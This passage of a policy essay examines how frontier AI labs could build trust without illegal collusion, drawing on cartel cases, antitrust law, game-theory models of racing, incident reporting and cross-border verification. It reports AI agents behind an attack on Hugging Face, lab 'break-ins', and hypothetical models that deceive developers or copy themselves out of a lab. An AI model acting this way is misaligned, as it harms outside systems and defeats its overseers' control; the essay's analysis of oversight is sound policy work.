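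An admission can make competitors think less of a lab's ability but more of its integrity. OpenAI revealed that one of its teams had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and that its leaders had not understood them. The disclosure reflects badly on OpenAI's ability to control its models, but OpenAI made it voluntarily, when it could have described only the attack.

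An admission is stronger evidence of honesty when the company could have kept quiet. Suppose a competitor thinks a lab is equally likely to be candid or secretive. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, so even a secretive company might have admitted its role before investigators found it. If 95% of candid companies and 70% of secretive ones would have done so, the admission raises the competitor's estimate of the chance that the lab is candid from 50% to only 58%. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about its fourth break-in. If 80% of candid companies and 20% of secretive ones would have disclosed that, disclosing it raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

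A lab's response to an accident can also be a costly signal. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack, and at the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant. A careless company would have been reluctant to pause, but competitors can't observe the pause directly, and METR and Redwood did not check it.

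A lab that discloses its accidents can also look worse than a competitor that hides them. OpenAI has published far more cases than Anthropic, but nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the models rather than from how each company searched and what it counted. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated independently and in more depth. If every lab used the same rules, publishing many incidents would be less embarrassing, and outsiders could learn more from a lab's short list.

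The 2026 disclosures probably built more trust between the labs than they destroyed, though the evidence is thin. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Within two months of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic was planning a standards authority with OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic had its own break-ins to explain, so it had little to gain by calling OpenAI uniquely careless.

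### Distrust from outside

Much of the criticism of AI labs comes from people who don't run one, so it is weak evidence of whether the labs trust each other. When OpenAI added its clause about competitors, Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, the president of a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Most of the anger Mowshowitz describes over Anthropic's new policy also came from outsiders. Competitors may even have welcomed the change, since one lab's promise to pause alone can make the others look bad.

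Outsiders may also distrust a plan because the labs like it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. He thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He also argues that evaluators without government power behind them will end up working for the industry or being outmatched by it, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

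The labs' dealings with each other are better evidence of how much trust there is. Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude for product work but not for safety tests, and it withheld METR's best evidence because competitors could use it. In both cases it was protecting commercial knowledge. This distrust would remain even if every lab were certain the others would keep their safety promises.

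## When does trust between competitors become collusion?

Some of the distrust between AI labs is good for their customers. Companies that can't rely on each other have to keep improving their products and holding down prices. If they trust each other enough, they can agree to stop, at the expense of customers who had no say in the agreement.

Economists use the same repeated game to explain both honest cooperation and cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to limit competition. Suppose *n* companies split a monopoly's profit equally, and any company that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one year before the cartel collapses permanently. By the condition for repeated play given earlier, the cartel can last if *d*, the weight on next year's profit, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two companies and 0.8 for five.

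Cheating is more profitable the longer it goes unnoticed. If one of two companies could cheat for two years before the other found out, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71. Cartel members therefore want to see each other's sales figures so that they can detect cheating sooner.

In the early 1990s, the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, used a trade association as cover for their meetings. They reported their monthly sales to one member, the Japanese company Ajinomoto, and planned for any company that sold more than its quota to buy from one that had sold less. An informant recorded the president of ADM, the American member, telling Ajinomoto's managers that at his company competitors were friends and customers were the enemy. ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid.

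### How long cartels last

In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels from many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but more often they broke down because new competitors entered the market or because members couldn't agree on how to adjust when the market changed.

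Levenstein and Suslow later studied 81 international cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011). About 80% ended because antitrust authorities intervened, but that figure overstates how well enforcement works, since the sample contained only cartels that the authorities had caught. Cartels were less likely to collapse without intervention if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to collapse if they punished suspected cheats. Punishment may be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause, but the result resembles the Harvard experiment, in which lenient players did well when they couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal.

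Regular meetings, shared data and a tolerant way of handling lapses would help AI labs keep a safety agreement for the same reasons they help a cartel. An antitrust authority therefore has to look at what the companies agreed to do.

### The German carmakers

On July 8, 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had run a cartel from June 2009 to October 2014. The companies had been holding technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust from a separate tank. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

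At these meetings the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission cut Volkswagen's fine by 45% for helping the investigation. Authorities offer such rewards partly to spread distrust among cartel members, by giving each a reason to fear that another will confess first.

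This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. It reduced all the fines by 20% because the case was new in this respect, and sent the companies guidance on which parts of their cooperation had raised no concern:

| Raised no concern | Broke the law |
|---|---|
| A standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck | Agreeing on tank sizes and refill distances |
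| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Sharing expected AdBlue consumption |
| Jointly developing a software platform for dosing it | Removing doubt about whether anyone would exceed the legal minimum |

The same engineers could have discussed both columns at one meeting. A standard filler neck let drivers refill any car at any pump and left each company free to make its cars cleaner, but the agreement on tanks took away much of the reason to do so. Similarly, AI labs could agree to each run at least a certain set of safety tests, but an agreement not to run more would look much like the carmakers' agreement on tanks.

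A joint slowdown is harder to classify. Like the carmakers, the labs would be limiting technical development. They would have to argue that their purpose was different, since the carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public and the labs would be holding back one that might endanger it. American courts have been reluctant to accept that kind of defense.

### What American law forbids

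Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A lab that delays a release on its own does not violate it, even if competitors then independently do the same. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the companies' reasons. Customers who win a private suit can collect three times their losses.

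Joint research normally gets the more forgiving test because it can produce something no member would have developed alone. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, passed three years before chipmakers founded SEMATECH, guarantees that test to qualifying ventures. Members that notify the government and later lose a lawsuit owe only the plaintiff's actual losses. Congress has since extended the act to joint production and to organizations that set standards. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements to restrict output. It also doesn't cover exchanges of prices or sales figures that aren't needed for the research.

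Competitors can't count on safety as a legal defense for agreeing not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers, but doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

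Competitors also have less official advice than they once did. From 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. One zone covered joint research ventures if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside the venture. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to the Justice Department. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, when several antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked for the safety zones back.

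### What AI labs could agree on

American courts have yet to say how these rules apply to safety agreements between AI labs, so the rankings here are only a rough guide:

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety test results | Low for public models | Revealing what unreleased models can do or when they will come out |
| Sharing incidents | Low | Adding plans for products or prices |
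| Agreeing on safety standards | Low to moderate | Shutting out competitors, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| Agreeing to slow down | High | Binding commitments and penalties |

Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. He sees a possible precedent for sharing information about incidents in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that warn each other about hacking threats. Some warnings between labs might already fit its wording, but an AI model that deceives its own developers probably wouldn't count as a hacking threat. This is one reason he wants Congress to write an exemption that mentions AI.

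The best-developed plan for a joint slowdown comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. It would work as follows:

1. Each lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs.
3. The other labs stop developing similar models.
4. The labs investigate the danger and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

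The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the risk is small. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering their reasons. Each lab could instead sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

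He also identifies a more basic problem, which is that labs need firm commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for cheating to trust a pause, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. A vague promise to slow down is safer in court, but it gives competitors much less reason to slow down themselves.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could run into the same difficulty. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Stopping alone would be lawful, but assisting a competitor requires the competitor's consent, so Felstead thinks the arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output. The charter's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to keep the promise.

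A law that ordered labs to pause would mostly remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

### The waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allowed (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. He cited airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

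OpenAI is probably right about exchanging test methods and accident reports, which resembles what airlines do. But airlines don't agree to fly less, so the comparison doesn't apply to a joint limit on the pace of development.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies made an agreement to slow down, largely in public, on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't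 object to the companies asking for regulation. They give up little by conceding this, since the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who lobby together for a law.

The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and praising a competitor's essay doesn't obviously commit a company to anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of private talks may help the plaintiffs more than the public statements do, though he said the talks were about safety. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them.

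The lawsuit shows a weakness in Amodei's request. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still do so. Only Congress could give the labs full protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Banks and Schiff's proposal would protect warnings between labs, but an agreement to slow down goes beyond sharing information.

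Ferguson, who had complained about the missing guidelines, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is reasonable, but the requests are compatible, because a lab that wanted a binding law but expected Congress to take years to pass it might well want permission to cooperate in the meantime.

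In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested that the labs request business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition, because they have no expertise in safety and could later face demands to weigh any other social goal. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many people answered, so the answers can't be taken as representative of the field. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves the labs more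 room to cooperate than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

### Do common standards shut out smaller developers?

Even a lawful safety standard can protect the companies that write it from competition. Suppose outside testing costs $10 million for each new model. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it after release. A standard that required either would exclude these developers, however much they could spend.

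The Trump administration called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao called it a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Karpf observed that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was already winning it and preparing to go public. The European Union's top antitrust official has argued that competition makes AI less risky (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

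Companies have used safety standards to keep out competing products. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe, who said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The worry about fumes may have been sincere, but the steel makers also had a financial interest in the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law for packing the meeting.

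Defenders of common standards reply that rules can exempt small developers. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most start-ups fall well below both thresholds. An exemption based on size becomes harder to justify as smaller companies learn to build dangerous models cheaply, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.

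Thresholds also do little to help a large open-weight developer such as Meta. If its model were too dangerous to release without monitoring, the standard would be meant to exclude it. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell access to closed models and would gain customers from the exclusion, so the standards authority they are planning would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to exclude it.

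## Which of these mechanisms would work between frontier AI labs?

Antitrust law limits what AI labs can agree on, but they could lawfully use most of the mechanisms that have built trust between other rivals. A mechanism that worked in a similar industry may still not work between AI labs, because companies in that industry may have competed less. Nuclear power is a popular comparison, since an accident at one company can ruin the others. But American utilities began inspecting each other when few of them competed for customers, and AI labs compete for the same ones.

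A safer method is to ask what made each mechanism work and whether AI labs have it too. Six conditions recur in the historical cases:

- Shared fate. Labs partly meet this condition. A catastrophe could bring strict laws down on all of them, but after a smaller accident at one lab, its customers may just move to another.
- Detectable breaches. Competitors can see what a lab releases but not what it is training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more chips, which are harder to hide.
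- Steps small enough to limit exposure. Labs meet this condition well, because they can share one warning or test one model and stop if they get nothing back.
- Many future rounds. Labs release models often enough to have many chances to reward or punish each other, unless one of them expects to win soon.
- Safety knowledge that labs can separate from competitive knowledge. This varies by topic. A warning about a trick that defeats safeguards gives little away. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques, such as training with human feedback, also make models perform better.
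- A third party able to punish. Labs mostly fail this condition. The White House Accord has no penalties, and the American government's planned review of models before release is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would share the details only with companies that might take part, so the public couldn't check whether a lab had kept to them.

Labs have barely tried most of these mechanisms with each other, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the six conditions, not findings. High confidence means that a different result would be surprising.

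| Mechanism | Main obstacle | Most useful change | Labs in one country | Labs in rival countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff exchange | Visitors learn trade secrets | Lend staff to a neutral body | Works for narrow topics (medium confidence) | Needs both governments' approval (high) |
| Mutual testing | Tests of unreleased models reveal a lab's plans | A neutral tester reports only agreed results | Works for public models (high), doubtful for unreleased ones (medium) | Works for shared methods on harmless topics (medium) |
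| Confidential incident reporting | Nobody notices silence | A neutral recipient and legal protection | Works (high) | Works for some incidents that cross borders (low) |
| Peer inspection | Inspectors work for competitors | Neutral inspectors with a regulator behind them | Works for security and little else (medium) | Unlikely to work (high) |
| Resident outside evaluators | The lab can send them away | A legal right to stay, at every lab | Works for checking specific promises (medium) | Unlikely without a treaty (high) |
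| Hotline | Nobody has to answer | Named staff, deadlines and drills | Works in emergencies (high) | Works if leaders keep it open (medium) |
| Unilateral gestures | Rivals may just pull ahead | Small, temporary steps that others can check | Builds some trust but slows rivals little (medium) | Builds a little trust at best (low) |

### Reporting accidents and answering calls

Confidential incident reporting is the most likely to work because it requires little from the labs, and a rival could not easily use the information, such as the configuration error behind Anthropic's break-ins, to improve its products.

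Often only the lab knows what its model did, so other labs depend on it to report problems. Removing names from reports helped persuade pilots to report to NASA, but it would probably do less to persuade AI labs. There are many pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, and an engineer who reads how a model behaved may guess whose it was. Labs probably need limits on how recipients use a report, such as a ban on using it in lawsuits or advertising, more than they need anonymity.

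*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends some of these protections. A sharing body would define in advance which incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities it covers, keep product plans out, and enforce rules about who can see what. It would also have to guard its database closely, since a thief could learn every member's weaknesses from it.

Written reports are too slow for an attack in progress. After Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, OpenAI took another three or four days to trace it to its own agents. With a hotline to every lab, Hugging Face could have asked them all to check their agents the day it announced the attack, and they might have found the source sooner. A hotline would cost almost nothing and reveal few secrets, but it would work only if the person who answers has the authority to act.

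In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that labs have planned much more carefully for preventing accidents than for responding to them together. In a crisis, they might be discussing what to do for the first time. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which labs, cloud providers and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a set of possible emergencies. For example, a lab might promise to disconnect its agents from the internet within an hour of a credible warning. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

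Each lab could also post a bond and lose it if it didn't act as promised. That would make the plan a costly signal, because a lab that meant to break its promise would expect to lose the money. But someone would have to decide whether the emergency had occurred, and AI incidents can be hard to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a lab but fails to improve itself any further. Labs may also resist precise promises because vague ones leave them freer to compete.

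### Testing, inspecting and borrowing staff

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that competitors can test each other's public models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but the tester would learn how good the models are and perhaps when they will come out. The testing methods can also be valuable to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find the limits of its abilities and improves its work on many tasks.

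Labs could reduce both problems by agreeing on the tests in advance and letting a neutral organization run them. Competitors would learn only whether a model had passed. That might be enough for the two companies in the opening example to decide whether to delay a release.

Labs would first need to agree on what counts as passing a safety test. Without a common threshold, a lab can't tell whether a rival has broken a promise to test enough. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries helped to write, treats thresholds for unacceptable risk as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that developers would gain from sharing them even with competitors. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contributed, though not on behalf of their companies.

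Outside testers also need to know that a lab won't punish them for finding something embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for legal protection for testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Even without such a law, labs can promise in a contract not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts.

Peer inspection is harder because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic checking its security would probably see things that OpenAI could use. A staff exchange has the same problem over a longer period, and the host might also hire the visitor. SEMATECH promised its members not to hire their visiting staff, but labs that made the same promise to each other could face antitrust trouble, so a neutral body would be a safer host.

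Such a body could employ its own inspectors and borrow lab staff only for areas every lab wants to improve, such as protecting models from theft. Like INPO, it would probably need the backing of a regulator.

### Outside evaluators who stay

Resident evaluators can see a lab's secrets without working for a competitor, so they avoid the main problem with peer inspection. Their position at Anthropic is still weak because the company could end the arrangement. Scher points to a stronger arrangement at American nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors since 1978 and owners can't remove them.

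To reassure competitors, evaluators should probably answer narrower questions than METR did in its review of Anthropic's pace, such as whether a lab has kept to the waiting period Amodei proposed. A yes or no would reveal little else about the lab. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a lab's code and experiment records and report only violations to inspectors. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the lab had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the reviewing system.

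Employees can help too. Scher proposes that at least five people in different parts of a company regularly sign statements, and that whistleblowers receive rewards like those from the SEC, the American financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If 20 people know that a lab is cheating and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. People in a tight-knit team wouldn't decide independently, so the real chance could be much lower.

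A lab that accepts outside evaluators when its competitors don't is the only one exposed. Anthropic has done this with METR, but it would have more reason to let evaluators tell competitors about its unreleased models if those competitors accepted the same terms.

### Going first

A lab that slows down alone may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing to build AI that outperforms human scientists. Each lab spends half its computing power on making models more capable, and the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab nearly stops this research, the other two cut their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same slow pace, the chance falls to 6%.

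These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts, since Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario. The model also leaves out the main reason for making a gesture, which is to show rivals what a lab intends. In the model, the other labs already know what their rival wants, so they learn nothing about its intentions when it slows down. A gesture that slows nobody else could still make a later agreement more likely.

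A lab that makes a gesture to build trust should choose one that competitors can check. They may mistake a delayed release for a technical problem. The delay would be better evidence if the lab announced it in advance, limited it to a month and let resident evaluators confirm it. Keeping it that short would also fit Osgood's advice to start small.

### When one lab expects to win

*The Singapore Consensus* compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but cooperate on aviation safety. Boeing and Airbus can each expect the other to be around in 20 years, but an AI lab's managers may think that one company's models will soon improve themselves so fast that nobody else can catch up. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes this easier to imagine, though it doesn't show that any lab is about to gain such a lead.

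Suppose two labs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and follow the grim rule. They value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. Each year there is some chance, *h*, that one lab gains a decisive lead and the game ends. The winner gets 40 and the loser gets nothing. The labs are equally likely to win if both cooperated or both cheated that year, but a lab that cheated alone wins 75% of the time.

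Cheating gains a lab 2 points at once and a better chance at the prize, for a total of

2 + 0.9 × *h* × 0.25 × 40 = 2 + 9*h*.

As a result, the lab loses 2 points in every later year that the game continues. If *w* = 0.9(1 − *h*) is the weight on next year, these losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

| Chance each year of a decisive lead | Gain from cheating | Cost in lost cooperation |
|---|---|---|
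| 10% | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Cheating becomes worthwhile when the chance of a decisive lead reaches about 25%. Without the prize, cooperation would last until the chance reached about 44%, so the prize is a large part of what undermines it. The numbers are invented, but a likelier decisive lead increases the gain from cheating and reduces the loss. A lab that isn't hoping for such a lead may also cheat if it thinks its competitor is.

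The law can punish a lab that no longer needs its competitors. At 30%, a lab gains a net 1.3 points by cheating, so a one-in-five chance of a 10-point penalty would deter it. But the government would have to act before the lab had won, because a fine afterward might mean little to the winner. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a faster penalty, which is to let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This could work because many of the steps in making the chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

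The law would also have to cover speed. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to do little to slow the race.

Slower development would help labs cooperate. If limits cut the yearly chance of a decisive lead from 30% to 20%, cooperating would again be in each lab's interest. But the labs would have to cooperate to adopt the limits. They probably have the best chance of doing so early, while they are roughly level and none is confident of winning.

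The third reply is that a lab won't race toward a disaster that would ruin it too. If the cheat would lose 40 points in a disaster, cheating at 30% stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of one by more than about 3 percentage points. Drew Fudenberg, one of the economists behind the Harvard experiment, studied this possibility with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

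Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, and that safety research advances half as fast as the companies can. If the danger is the same however far ahead of safety research they get, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

- Below about a 12% chance of disaster a year, the companies race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the pace of safety research.
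- Between 12% and 22%, they may either race or stay at the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 22%, they can still stay at the safe pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer stable.

The middle case resembles an assurance game, so trust could decide the outcome. But this holds only if the danger is quite large and managers believe that it is. A manager who puts the danger at 5% would race. In the middle case, a company that cheats can also build a long lead before anyone responds if rivals learn of its advances only when it releases a model. The safe pace then lasts only if rivals find out soon enough, which is a good argument for resident evaluators who can report sooner.

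In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep earning profits even when they fall behind, and neither can win for good, which makes the model too optimistic when applied to frontier AI labs. Gan's model does include a prize, though arriving first doesn't guarantee it. If each lab has to account for all the danger its own research creates, as it might under strict liability, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the reward for arriving first cuts it to 12%. But if racing carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, making labs account for the danger slows them more than removing the reward does.

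Shared losses therefore help most when every lab agrees that the danger is great, and labs don't agree. Law is probably the strongest of the three replies because it can restrain a manager who sees no danger and expects to win.

### Labs in rival countries

An American lab and a Chinese lab have no common regulator, and each government may see the other country's lab as a military threat. This rules out some mechanisms that might work within one country. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors live at its leading labs, and each would suspect visiting engineers of spying. Academics can collaborate more freely. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign author.

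Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety topics rivals could safely work on together. They considered four risks: the work might make AI more powerful in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They then judged four areas:

| Area | Main concern | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | A rival might hide a flaw that lets it cheat | More suitable |
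| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an incident | A country might push standards that favor its own companies | More suitable |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research | A rival might misuse or tamper with it | Less suitable |
| Ways of evaluating models | Testing for dangerous abilities can reveal secrets | Less suitable |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification favorably because it usually confirms something a country has already claimed, such as how much computing power it used. To keep a rival from hiding a flaw in a jointly built tool, they suggest publishing the code and paying people to find mistakes. The encryption standard that the US government chose in 2000 is a good precedent. Two Belgians designed it, and it won an open competition in which experts from many countries tried to break the entries. Bucknall and colleagues based their judgments on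 reasoning about the risks rather than observing actual projects, so those judgments are a guide to where to start.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A lab that found a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself might share it with competitors, if the method didn't also show them how to build a better model.

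For emergencies, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common report format, specialist contacts in each country, deadlines for replying and joint exercises. These measures would fill some of the gaps in the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. Labs would probably have to send most warnings through their governments, which could delay or withhold them. The table therefore shows much lower confidence for reporting across borders than for reporting within one country.

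Verifying a slowdown would be much harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on hardware that would let companies or governments prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their technology. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 possible mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most, including meters built into chips and proof of how a lab trained a model, are still in development. Each side would also have to worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to collect evidence of a cluster's activity without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

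Even good technology might go unused. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking and inspections are technically feasible but sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could easily be the larger obstacle. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

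Chips could also serve as a reward. Belfield proposes that countries accept international monitoring of their AI companies in return for the right to import the most advanced chips. The United States already restricts sales to China, so threatening to cut them off would have less force than it would against a country that buys freely. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions, but it would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would keep its side of the agreement.
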